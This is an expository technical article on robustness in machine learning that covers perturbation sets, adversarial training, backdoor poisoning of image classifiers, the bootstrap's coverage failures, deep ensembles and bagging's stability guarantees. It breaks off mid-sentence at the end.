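# Dropout, bagging, bootstrapping and adversarial training as robustness methods, and what each is known to guarantee

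## Kinds of perturbation and kinds of guarantee

In machine learning, robustness is a trained model's ability to keep predicting well when conditions change. Sensor noise in a photograph, a memory fault that erases some of the model's stored numbers, or a few wrongly labelled training examples can change the output even though the right answer is the same. Four techniques are often recommended to make models more robust. The bootstrap resamples the original data set many times, with replacement, and repeats a calculation on each sample to see how much the result varies. Bagging (short for "bootstrap aggregating") trains a model on each of those samples and combines the models' predictions by averaging or voting. Dropout sets randomly chosen features or internal units to zero during training. Adversarial training searches for small changes to the training inputs that make the model fail, and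 trains the model on the changed inputs.

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, define robustness only relative to a stated domain of changes and a tolerated loss of performance. The claim that bagging or dropout "makes models robust" therefore means little without both.

### What can change: inputs, weights, training data

A learned model is a function f(x; w), where x is the input, such as the pixel values of an image, and w is the list of weights. The weights are numbers that a training procedure computes from a data set S of labelled examples. A perturbation can change x, w or S.

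Input perturbations affect individual predictions after training. Some are accidental, such as blur, file compression or snow on a traffic sign. Others are deliberate, including the imperceptible changes that researchers have known since 2013 can fool neural networks.

A weight perturbation affects every later prediction. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) studies the "stuck-at-zero" fault, in which a manufacturing defect, wear or an attacker makes a weight on a chip permanently read as zero.

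Training-data perturbations act earliest, because a different S gives a different w. The mildest case is removing a single example, and a method's stability measures how little this changes the result. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) divides deliberate changes into poisoning, which aims to ruin accuracy on ordinary test data, and backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, the adversary plants a trigger pattern in some training examples, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input.

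### Perturbation sets and robust error

Any precise claim about "small" input changes needs a list of the changes it covers. The perturbation set U(x) contains every altered version of x that an adversary may choose. Usually it is a ball: all inputs z within some distance ε of x. Three ways of measuring the change r = z − x, with coordinates r₁, …, r_d, are common:

- ‖r‖∞ = max |rᵢ|, the largest change to any one coordinate
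- ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + … + r_d²), the Euclidean length
- ‖r‖₁ = |r₁| + … + |r_d|, the total change

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers, used the customary limits of 4/255, 2 and 75 for these norms. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an adversary can change each value by at most about 1.6% of the range under the first limit, and can take 75 values from black to full brightness under the last. A perturbation set need not be a ball. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) also considered small rotations and shifts. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give only 49 versions of an image.

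For an example (x, y) drawn at random from the population, with y the correct label, the two error rates are:

- clean error: R(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]
- robust error: R_U(f) = Pr[ f(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) ]

Clean accuracy is one minus the clean error. Nobody can compute R(f) exactly, since the population is unknown. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual substitute, the share of mistakes on a held-out test set. Robust error is harder still to measure because U(x) is usually too large to search in full. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each may move by up to eight steps of 1/255 in either direction, U(x) holds up to 17 to the power 3,072 images. An attack algorithm searches only part of this set and can miss an image that the model gets wrong. Robust accuracy under a stated attack is therefore at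 least as high as the true worst-case accuracy, apart from sampling error in the test set.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 input coordinates by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Every coordinate may move by 0.03, which is close to the 8/255 common in image experiments.

If a coin flip decides the direction of each move, every coordinate adds +0.003 or −0.003 to the score, and most of these contributions cancel. The standard deviation of the total shift is 0.003 × √1,000, about 0.095. An adversary who knows the weights matches each direction to the sign of its weight, so the contributions add up to 0.003 × 1,000 = 3. The two perturbations have the same largest change to any coordinate and the same Euclidean length, but the adversary's choice of signs produces a shift about 32 times the standard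 deviation of the random one.

If the score for some input is 1, random signs must shift it by more than ten standard deviations to change the answer. Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sums of independent terms) puts the chance of this below 10⁻²⁴, so a tester could run a billion random trials and see no failure. But an adversary can change the answer by perturbing each coordinate by 0.01, a third of the allowed amount.

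Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the square-root factor holds for linear classifiers in general. In d dimensions, with high probability and up to constant factors, a change in a random direction must be √d times as long as the shortest label-altering change before it alters the label too. They extended the result to curved decision boundaries whose curvature is small enough. If an adversary can pick the worst change only within a random m-dimensional subspace, the factor becomes √(d/m), so control over 1% of the dimensions is enough to reduce it to 10. An earlier calculation in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had given a factor of at least 15 for one linear classifier in 2,500 dimensions.

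Trained networks show the same gap. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, against both kinds of noise at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. "Random noise" below is the average share of randomly perturbed copies that keep the right label, counting only images the model classifies correctly before perturbation. The column for AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, counts all test images.

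| Training | Clean accuracy | Random noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The different denominators cannot explain a fall from 97.64% to zero. Zhang and colleagues also tried training on uniform random noise, which raised the random-noise figure to 99.12% but left accuracy under one strong attack at 0.02%. If no member of U(x) fools the model, a random member cannot fool it either, but resisting random members proves little about the worst one.

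*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents a middle position, "probabilistic robustness", which requires correct answers on most of the perturbation set and allows failure on a small share. This is a sensible target for accidental perturbations but a poor one against an adversary, who will look for the perturbations that cause those failures.

### Five kinds of assurance

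Surviving known attacks is the weakest evidence of robustness, because a better attack may still succeed. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) to resist attacks in all three norms, using attacks that follow the model's gradient, the direction in which its error grows fastest. The network seemed to resist these attacks, but attacks that don't use the gradient cut its accuracy to 52%. It had seemed robust partly because training had made the gradient useless for finding attacks, an effect known as gradient masking.

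The remaining kinds of guarantee are based on proofs. An experiment can show that one of a theorem's assumptions fails in a particular case, but it cannot refute a correct theorem.

An asymptotic result describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit. Much of the classical justification for the bootstrap has this form. Because such a result concerns only the limit, no finite experiment can contradict it, and it guarantees nothing definite about a data set of 500 examples. It does not apply when its assumptions fail (often that the examples are independent draws), and it has little practical use when the sample is too small for the limit to be a good approximation.

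A bound on the average holds at a finite sample size and typically limits the expected error over random draws of the training set. Even if the expected robust error is at most 1%, one training run in a hundred could produce a model that always fails. By Markov's inequality, at most one run in ten can have a robust error of 10% or more, and this limit can't be tightened without further information. A single bad run doesn't contradict the bound, but a long series of runs whose average clearly exceeds it would show that an assumption is false, such as the assumption that the test and training data come from the same population.

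A bound with high probability limits the bad runs directly. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved one for a form of bagging in which each model has the fewest possible worst-case errors on its own bootstrap sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error of the majority vote is at most a constant times

(d + log(1/δ)) / n,

where n is the number of training examples and d is a measure of how rich the class of candidate models is. Confidence is cheap here: going from a 1-in-10 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure raises log(1/δ) only from 2.3 to 6.9. The conditions are more demanding. The examples must be independent draws from the population on which the model will work, the class must contain models with robust error arbitrarily close to zero, and training must really find a model with the fewest worst-case errors. The last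 condition is doubtful for neural networks, where adversarial training only approximates the search. And the bound limits the share of future inputs that fail without identifying which ones.

The quantity d is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that label numbers "yes" at or above some threshold and "no" below it can give a single point either label. They can't label the left of two points "yes" and the right one "no", so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that label points "yes" only inside an interval can label two points in all four ways but can't produce yes–no–yes on three, so their VC dimension is 2. Linear scores with 1,000 freely adjustable weights have VC dimension 1,000. In Montasser's bound, doubling d roughly doubles the number of examples needed for the same robust error.

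A certificate is a proof that nothing in U(x) changes the model's prediction for x. In the linear example, the score can shift by at most 3, so an input with score 4 has a certificate and an input with score 1 does not. A counterexample inside U(x) would refute the certificate and reveal a mistake in the proof or in the software that produced it. The certificate does not cover changes outside U(x). A wrong prediction can also have a valid certificate, because the certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same.

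This ranking orders each kind of guarantee by how much doubt it leaves within its own scope. A certificate for a radius far smaller than that of any realistic attack may be less useful in practice than good test results against strong attacks at a realistic radius.

### Why a guarantee does not carry over

A guarantee covers the changes in its perturbation set, and its proof usually depends on quantities specific to those changes. In the linear example, changing every input coordinate by ε shifts the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, while changing every weight by ε shifts it by at most ε‖x‖₁. Here ‖w‖₁ is 100, so changing every input coordinate by 0.01 can shift the score by at most 1. If the input's 1,000 coordinates average 0.5 in absolute value, ‖x‖₁ is 500, and changing every weight by 0.01 can shift the score by as much as 5.

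In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) derived bounds of this type for networks with many layers. In their tests on MNIST, the adversarially trained network was less robust to weight changes than the ordinary one. Dangarikar and Merkel found the same with stuck-at-zero faults, where the adversarially trained network was clearly worse once more than about 20% of the weights had failed. They had five runs, with standard deviations sometimes above 30 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Adversarial training can't simply be reused against weight changes because, as *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) points out, the attack and the training procedure would both be adjusting the same weights.

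Whether adversarial training protects against altered training data depends on which input changes the model trains against. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) planted a small checkerboard trigger in 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. After adversarial training against changes of up to 12/255 per pixel value, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time. Adversarial training against small displacements of pixels cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero, with accuracy on clean images around 85%, but it did not work well against a faint trigger blended over the whole image.

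Robustness to one set of input changes can conflict with robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a two-class task with one strong coordinate, usually equal to the label (+1 or −1), and many weak coordinates, each only slightly correlated with the label. An adversary who may change every coordinate a little can reverse the correlation of all the weak ones while barely changing the strong one. An adversary whose changes may total at most 2 across all coordinates can flip the strong one but has far too little to reverse the rest. They proved that no classifier's error, averaged over the two adversaries, can be below 50%, the error from always guessing the same label. The task is artificial, and they do not present it as evidence that real data must behave this way.

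Measurements on real data are mixed on whether training against one kind of perturbation protects against others. In a test of malware detectors, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that training against attacks that rewrite the program gave no protection against small changes to every pixel of the program's image representation. Training against the pixel changes did not consistently protect against the rewriting attacks. The results in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* are more favourable. Across 80 combinations of pretrained model and training objective, all trained against one norm, models that were more accurate under one condition tended to be more accurate under the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. However, one of the five conditions was unperturbed images, so some of that correlation probably reflects differences in the models'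 general accuracy.

A guarantee of low clean error does not carry over to robust error either. In ordinary learning, if a class of models has finite VC dimension and there is enough data, the model in the class with the fewest training errors will also do well on new examples. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) recounts a counterexample for the robust case, in which the class has VC dimension 1 but, for a particular perturbation set, no method that must output a single member of the class can learn robustly, however many examples it has. Methods that may combine several members can still learn robustly in this case.

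## The bootstrap: measuring how much a result depends on the sample

A model's training set is one of many possible random samples from the same population. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates how much the result would vary across those samples. It therefore addresses only perturbations of the training data that come from random sampling.

### The procedure

Suppose someone has computed a number T from n examples. T could be an average, a regression coefficient or a network's prediction for one input. The bootstrap then works as follows:

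1. Draw n examples at random from the data set, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Repeat the whole calculation on this bootstrap sample, including any training, and record the result T*.
3. Do this B times, often several hundred.
4. Use the standard deviation of the B results as an estimate of how much T would vary across fresh data sets.

Ideally the fresh data sets would come from the population itself. Since nobody has the population, the observed data stand in for it.

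Putting examples back after each draw is essential, because n draws without replacement would return the original data set. The probability of not drawing a particular example is 1 − 1/n for one draw and (1 − 1/n)ⁿ for all n draws. The second probability is 0.349 for n = 10 and approaches 1/e, about 0.368, as n grows. A bootstrap sample from a large data set therefore contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Roughly 37% of the originals appear once, 18% twice and 8% three times or more.

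Take five waiting times of 3, 5, 6, 8 and 18 minutes, with an average of 8 and a median of 6. Three possible bootstrap samples are:

| Bootstrap sample | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 5, 8, 18 | 7.8 | 5 |
| 3, 3, 5, 6, 6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 5, 6, 8, 18, 18 | 11.0 | 8 |

With so few values, we can calculate the exact standard deviation that infinitely many resamples would give, which is 2.35 for the average and 3.09 for the median. The textbook formula for the average gives 2.63, so the bootstrap is about 11% too low here. The two differ by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which hardly matters for 500 examples. The bootstrap is most useful for statistics like the median, which has no equally simple formula, because the same four steps apply to almost anything a computer can calculate.

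The recorded results also give a confidence interval. If q(u) is the value below which a fraction u of the differences T* − T fall, a 95% interval runs from T − q(0.975) to T − q(0.025). Its nominal coverage is 95%, meaning that 95% of such intervals should contain the true value if one repeated the whole study many times on fresh data. The actual coverage is the percentage of those intervals that would contain the true value.

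### Measuring sensitivity without reducing it

None of these steps changes T. Raising B from 200 to 20,000 gives a more precise estimate of the spread, but the average waiting time is still 8 minutes and just as uncertain. Making a prediction less sensitive to the sample requires a further step, such as bagging.

The bootstrap also can't detect a problem that affects the data set as a whole. If we resampled the images from Gao and colleagues' backdoor experiment, about 0.5% of each bootstrap sample would have the planted trigger, as in the original data, so nearly every refitted model would probably learn the same backdoor. The spread of the models' predictions on the attacked inputs would then be small.

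"Bootstrapping" has two other common meanings in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, it means updating an estimate of future reward using the model's own estimate for the next situation. In self-training, a model labels new data and then trains on those labels. Both can reinforce the model's existing mistakes. Neither involves resampling or measures variability, so the guarantees below do not apply to them.

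### The classical guarantee and the sample maximum

Let θ be the true value that T estimates. The bootstrap is consistent if, as n grows, the distribution of √n(T* − T) with the data held fixed approaches the same limit as the distribution of √n(T − θ). Under standard conditions, this is true for smooth statistics, such as averages and quantities that vary smoothly with averages. The examples must be independent and have finite variance, and the number of parameters must stay fixed as the data set grows. The guarantee is only asymptotic, so it does not bound the error at a given sample size.

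The standard example of the bootstrap failing is the largest value in a sample. If the data are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown limit θ, the probability that the sample maximum equals θ is zero. But a bootstrap sample has the same maximum as the original data whenever it includes the largest example, and the chance of that approaches 63% as the sample grows. So even with a large sample, the bootstrap assigns a probability of about 63% to an error of exactly zero, when the correct probability is zero. An average avoids this problem because each of the n examples contributes only 1/n of it, while the maximum depends entirely on one example.

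Deep (2026), in *Amortized Inference for Sampling Distributions Where the Bootstrap Fails*, measured the coverage of the resulting intervals for samples of 200. The table also shows the coverage of two alternatives. The first, the classical remedy, draws fewer than n examples each time, with or without replacement. The second, Deep's own method, uses a neural network that learns from simulated data sets how far a statistic tends to be from the truth. The nominal coverage is 95% throughout.

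| Statistic | Ordinary bootstrap | Smaller resamples | Deep's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of uniform data | 87.7% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Tail index (how fast extreme values become rare) | 91.3% | 86.2% | 95.1% |
| Average of data with infinite variance | 96.7% | 99.1% | 95.2% |
| 99% quantile, simulated financial returns | 72.4% | 72.0% | 94.7% |
| 99% quantile, real market returns | 73.0% | 72.2% | 86.8% |

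The 99% quantile is difficult because a sample of 200 has only about two observations above it. In 13.4% of samples (0.99²⁰⁰) there are none, so an interval whose ends are observed values can cover the true quantile at most 86.6% of the time. For the market figures, Deep treated the full history of each of five stock and currency series as the population and drew independent samples from it. The bootstrap's coverage ranged from 69.5% to 75.6% across the five.

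The row for infinite variance shows why coverage alone is not enough to judge a method. The bootstrap's intervals contained the true value often enough, but its estimated error distribution was about four times as far from the correct one as the network's.

Smaller resamples restore consistency in theory, but they need a correction for how fast the statistic converges, and that rate often depends on unknown features of the data. For the infinite-variance average, Deep supplied the correct rate. The network also depends on assumptions. When Deep tested it on maxima from distributions with a different shape near the upper limit, the network's coverage fell to 10% in one case and 5% in another, compared with 98% and 58% for the ordinary bootstrap. Training on a wider range of shapes restored the network's coverage to about 95%.

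### When there are many parameters

Least-squares linear regression is among the best-behaved statistical models, and the classical guarantee covers it when the number of predictors p is small compared with n. El Karoui and Purdom (2015), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, studied the case where p is a substantial fraction of n. They asked only whether the bootstrap gives a correct 95% interval for a single coefficient chosen in advance. Their main simulations used 500 examples with independent, normally distributed predictors and errors.

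There are two usual ways to bootstrap a regression, and they fail in opposite directions.

The residual bootstrap keeps the predictors fixed. It fits the model, collects the residuals (the differences between the observed and fitted values), and creates new responses by adding randomly chosen residuals to the fitted values. Its intervals are too narrow. They missed the true coefficient 10–15% of the time at p/n = 0.3 and about 20% at p/n = 0.5, instead of the intended 5%. This happens because a model with many coefficients partly fits the noise, so the residuals are smaller than the true errors and have only about 1 − p/n times their variance. At p/n = 0.5 this makes the intervals about 29% too short, which by itself would raise the error rate to roughly 17%.

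The pairs bootstrap resamples examples, keeping each predictor vector with its response. Its intervals are too wide, sometimes so wide that they are almost useless. El Karoui and Purdom proved for least squares that the estimated coefficients vary more across these bootstrap samples than across real data sets. This is partly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original examples. With 500 examples and 250 coefficients, that leaves about 316 distinct examples to estimate all 250 coefficients, which is much harder than the original problem. With more than about 316 coefficients, the least-squares solution would usually not be unique.

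For least squares, dividing each residual by √(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ measures how strongly example i pulls the fit towards itself, corrected the residual bootstrap's error rate in the simulations. The corresponding standard correction made no difference for regression methods designed to resist outliers. El Karoui and Purdom had more success resampling rescaled prediction errors, each from a model fitted without the example being predicted. They caution that their corrections depend on assumptions about how the data arose, so a universal fix may not exist.

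The bootstrap can also be unreliable for statistics other than regression coefficients. *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) examines the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is the variance of the data along their most variable direction. With 1,000 normally distributed examples and no direction truly more variable than any other, the bootstrap overestimated the variance of this statistic fourfold at p/n = 0.1 and up to sixtyfold at p/n = 0.5. It worked well only when the leading direction was far more variable than the rest, which makes the problem effectively low-dimensional even though the data have many coordinates.

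Modern models often have more parameters than examples, and they rely on regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to choose among the many possible fits. *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this penalty also makes the bootstrap reliable. It covers ridge regression, which is least squares with such a penalty, and penalised logistic regression, a standard classifier. For both, it derives formulas for the bias and variance that resampling methods estimate when the number of examples n and the number of parameters d both grow with the ratio n/d fixed.

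They found that the estimates are reliable only when n/d is large. With fewer examples than parameters the estimates are inconsistent, even with the best possible penalty. The data in this analysis come from exactly the type of model being fitted, so a wrong model cannot be the cause. (Their literature review reports the 2015 regression result with the two schemes swapped. The original paper finds the residual version too narrow and the pairs version too wide.)

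These theorems and simulations show that the bootstrap's classical justification does not automatically extend to models with more weights than examples. They concern only linear models, so they do not prove that the bootstrap fails for neural networks.

### Neural networks

Large-sample formulas for uncertainty are hard to apply to a network's weights. In *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with w_i f_i Ensembles*, Benevedes and Thaler (2025) point out that training rarely finds the best possible weights, that the matrix in the formulas is so large that computing and inverting it takes too much computation, and that networks have so many weights that the data set is rarely large enough for the large-sample limit to be relevant. Refitting on bootstrap samples avoids the matrix but requires training many networks, and it doesn't resolve the other two difficulties.

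*Deep Bootstrap* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) replaces resampling with a generative model to build a confidence interval for the average response y at a given input x. The method first trains a conditional diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into plausible values of y for a given x. It then generates a new response for each original input, retrains the diffusion model on this artificial data set and records the new estimate of the average. Repeating everything after the initial training 200 times gives the spread of the estimates.

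Their theory assumes that inputs and responses lie in a bounded range, and that the probability density of y given x is smooth and stays between two positive constants. Under these conditions the learned distribution approaches the true one at a rate of n^(−β/(d + 1 + 2β)), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs and β measures smoothness. For β = 2, halving the error bound takes about 32 times as much data with five inputs and about 180 times with ten.

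The coverage theorem needs a stronger assumption, that the rescaled bootstrap errors have the same limiting distribution as the rescaled real errors. This is the consistency result one would most want proved, so the coverage guarantee is conditional on the bootstrap working. Chang and colleagues prove only that the two unscaled distributions converge. That is a weaker result because both distributions shrink towards zero as n grows, so they would converge even if one were always twice as wide as the other.

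In five simulated problems with five or ten inputs, the 95% intervals contained the true value at 93.8% to 94.8% of the test points. This is encouraging, particularly because the simulated responses were unbounded, which violated one of the assumptions. However, the networks were small, with two hidden layers of at most 64 units each, and were trained on roughly 100,000 to 200,000 examples, so the results are little evidence about networks with more weights than training examples. The percentages are also averages over test points for a fitted model, whereas a confidence interval's coverage is defined over repeated data sets.

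Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, study classifiers. They want to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more training data could remove. If p_b is the list of class probabilities from the b-th bootstrap model, and H is entropy (a measure of unpredictability, in bits), their estimate is

H(average of the p_b) − average of the H(p_b).

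Suppose one model gives "malignant" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The estimate is the difference, 0.53 bits, and reflects a disagreement that more data might settle. If both models give 0.5, the estimate is zero. The case is unpredictable under both models, and more examples of the same kind would not help.

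Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of this estimate to a standard Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty approaches 1 as the data set grows. The main assumptions are:

- some setting of the weights reproduces the true class probabilities exactly
- only one setting does so, and the data can distinguish it from all others
- the model is smooth enough, and its Fisher information matrix (which records how sharply the data pin down each combination of weights) is invertible
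- training comes very close to the best fit on every bootstrap sample
- the number of weights stays fixed while the number of examples grows

Jain and Bates call the first two assumptions doubtful for deep networks. The second is false for ordinary architectures, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. In networks with the common ReLU activation, doubling the weights entering a unit and halving those leaving it also keeps the output the same. The data therefore cannot determine the weights in some directions, so the Fisher information matrix is not invertible. The last assumption, that the number of weights stays fixed while the data grow without end, is a poor description of training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18, the network in two of their experiments, has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

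### Data variation and seed variation

Two networks can differ even when they have the same training data, because training starts from random weights and visits the examples in random order. The random seed controls both. Jain and Bates split their estimate into two parts that add up exactly:

- **resampling:** how much predictions differ between bootstrap samples, after averaging over seeds
- **seeds:** how much predictions differ between seeds, within one bootstrap sample

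To measure them, they trained 25 networks on each of 25 bootstrap versions of the data. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they trained 10 networks on each of 10 versions. Most of their experiments gave every example a random positive weight instead of using ordinary resampling, so no example dropped out entirely. Their theorem covers both methods. The last two columns show the resampling part as a fraction of the seed part.

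| Task | Training examples | Random weights | Ordinary resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The seed part was larger in every case, even when they cut CIFAR-10 to 5% of its size, where the fraction was 0.21. They also trained a deep ensemble (several networks with different seeds) on the full, unaltered data. The disagreement among these networks was 84–98% as large as the seed part, and it ranked the test inputs by uncertainty in nearly the same order. Jain and Bates conclude that a deep ensemble captures most of an asymptotically correct measure of uncertainty and needs much less computation than a full bootstrap.

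The measurements are useful, but they conflict with the theorem's assumptions. If training always came as close to a unique best fit as the theorem requires, two seeds would give almost the same model, and the seed part would become negligible compared with the resampling part as the data grew. A dominant seed part therefore indicates that these networks are far from meeting those assumptions, so the theorem does not guarantee that the ensemble's numbers are correct.

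Short training may have increased the variation between seeds. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained for only 15 passes through the data and averaged 83% accuracy, while the ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way in Zhang and colleagues' noise tests reached about 95%.

Jain and Bates also suggest that someone who wants to reduce uncertainty may gain more from a larger ensemble than from more data. That depends on how large the ensemble already is. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, write the variance of an average over M networks, all trained on the same data, as

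data variance + (seed variance)/M.

Averaging shrinks only the second term, the seed variance, because every network is trained on the same data set. As a rough illustration, suppose the seed variance is 1 and the data variance is 0.11, the ratio for CIFAR-10. The data then account for about 10% of the variance of a single network, but 73% of the variance of an average over 25. Adding networks beyond 25 can remove little of the remaining variance, and the disagreement among them does not measure the variance due to the data.

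To estimate the missing part for regression, Sluijterman and colleagues save a copy of each network late in its training. Once training finishes, they simulate new responses from the network's predictions and noise estimates, then repeat the final stretch of training from the saved copy, using the new responses. Because the repeat starts late, the network will probably settle near the same solution, so the change in its predictions should reflect the new data rather than a new seed. If the final stretch is a fraction r of the training, an ensemble of M networks takes as much computation as training M(1 + r) networks once.

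The resulting interval provably contains the true value with at least the nominal probability, for any number of networks. The proof assumes that both kinds of error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, so the guarantee does not cover systematic error that all the networks share. It also assumes that retraining on simulated responses changes the predictions as much, statistically, as retraining on a fresh data set would.

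## Bagging: averaging models to stabilise predictions

The bootstrap trains many models on resampled data to measure how much a result varies. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) proposed bagging, which uses the average of those models as the prediction. Averaging usually makes the prediction less sensitive to the training data. Bagging's main stability guarantee holds at finite sample sizes and needs no assumptions about where the data came from.

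### The algorithm and its variants

Bagging needs n training examples and any procedure that turns a data set into a model:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, also called a bag.
2. Train a base model on it.
3. Repeat both steps until there are B models.
4. For a new input, average the B predictions if they are numbers or probabilities. If they are class labels, choose the label with the most votes.

Breiman used 50 models for classification and 25 for regression. The models do not depend on one another, so they can train in parallel.

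Variants of bagging differ in how they draw the bags. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) analyses four of them together. In the table, m is the intended bag size and p is the probability that a bag contains a particular example.

| Variant | How to draw a bag | p |
|---|---|---|
| Classical bagging | m draws with replacement | 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m |
| Subbagging | m different examples | m/n |
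| Poissonised bagging | a random number of draws with replacement, m on average | 1 − e^(−m/n) |
| Bernoulli subbagging | a separate coin flip for each example | m/n |

When the bag size is fixed, choosing one example makes the others slightly less likely to be chosen. A random bag size removes this dependence, which simplifies the mathematics but hardly affects the guarantee.

### What averaging does to the variance

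Suppose each of the B predictions has variance v, and each pair has covariance c. The variance of their sum contains B variance terms and B(B − 1) covariance terms. Dividing by B² gives the variance of the average:

v/B + (B − 1)c/B.

For v = 1, c = 0.6 and B = 50, this is 0.02 + 0.588 = 0.608. Using 500 models instead of 50 only lowers it to about 0.601, and no number of models can bring it below 0.6. If the 50 models were uncorrelated, it would be 0.02.

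The limit c is the variance, across fresh data sets, of the prediction that infinitely many bags would give. This is because the bags are independent draws once the data set is fixed, so two models are correlated only because they share a data set.

In the example, v = 1 is the variance of a single model trained on a bootstrap sample. Without bagging, one would train on all the data, and that model may vary much less, so the fall from 1 to 0.608 may overstate how much bagging reduces variance.

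The sample average shows the difference. If the average of n examples has variance s, the average of a bootstrap sample has variance close to 2s, because resampling adds nearly as much variation as the data. Two such averages from the same data have covariance s. Bagging therefore cuts the variance from about 2s back to s, the variance of the original average. In the earlier example of five waiting times, the mean over all possible bootstrap averages is 8 minutes, the same as the original average.

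By contrast, bagging can reduce the variance of a rule with a sharp cut-off. Suppose the rule predicts 1 if the average of the training data exceeds some value and 0 otherwise, and the true mean lies exactly at that value. Across data sets, the ordinary rule predicts 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so its variance is 0.25. The bagged prediction is the share of bootstrap averages above the cut-off. In large samples this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, or about 0.083, which is two thirds lower. If the true mean were far from the cut-off, nearly every data set would give the same prediction and there would be little variance to remove.

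A decision tree is a sequence of such cut-offs. Each one tests whether a feature exceeds some value, and the result determines the next test. Changing a few training examples can change the first test and therefore every test below it, which is why trees gain so much from bagging.

### Breiman's tests, and when bagging hurts

Breiman compared single trees with 50 bagged trees. The first four rows below are averages over 100 random training/test splits, and the last row comes from a single split.

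| Data set | Error, single tree | Error, bagged trees | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4.9% | 2.8% | 43% |
| Simulated waveforms | 29.1% | 19.3% | 34% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 23.6% | 22% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 23.9% | 6% |
| Letter recognition | 12.6% | 6.4% | 49% |

The lowest possible error on the waveform data is 14%, so bagging removed about two thirds of the avoidable error. Breiman suspected that the improvement on the diabetes data was small because little improvement was possible, since the best of 22 methods in an earlier comparison had an error of 22.3% on those data.

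For numerical predictions, averaging over independent data sets can never increase the expected squared error. Bagging only approximates this because it draws all its bootstrap samples from one data set, and for stable methods the error this adds can outweigh the benefit of averaging. In a simulation with 60 examples and 30 predictors, Breiman found that bagging helped regressions that selected a few of the predictors but hurt those that used nearly all of them. He attributed this to the stability of the full regression. Having only about 38 distinct examples in each bootstrap sample to fit 30 coefficients probably also contributed.

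Voting can do more damage because it strengthens whatever tendency the base models share. Suppose the correct label for some input is A 90% of the time and B otherwise, and that a single model predicts A with probability 0.6. That model is right 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). The majority vote of many independently trained models would almost always be A, and so would be right about 90% of the time. But if each model predicts A with probability 0.4, a single model is right 42% of the time, while the majority vote is almost always B and is right only about 10% of the time.

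### A stability guarantee for any base model

Soloff and colleagues asked how stable bagging is when nothing is known about the base model. Fix an input x. Let f(x) be the prediction after training on all n examples, and f₋ᵢ(x) the prediction after training without example i. All predictions lie between 0 and 1. They use two definitions:

- **Average-case stability (ε, δ):** for every data set of size n and every x, at most a share δ of the examples satisfy |f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x)| > ε.
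- **Worst-case stability:** the change is at most ε whichever example one removes.

These definitions assume that training is deterministic. If it uses a random seed, the first definition limits the probability of a large change, averaged over examples, and the second limits that probability for each example.

They proved that bagging with infinitely many bags has average-case stability whenever

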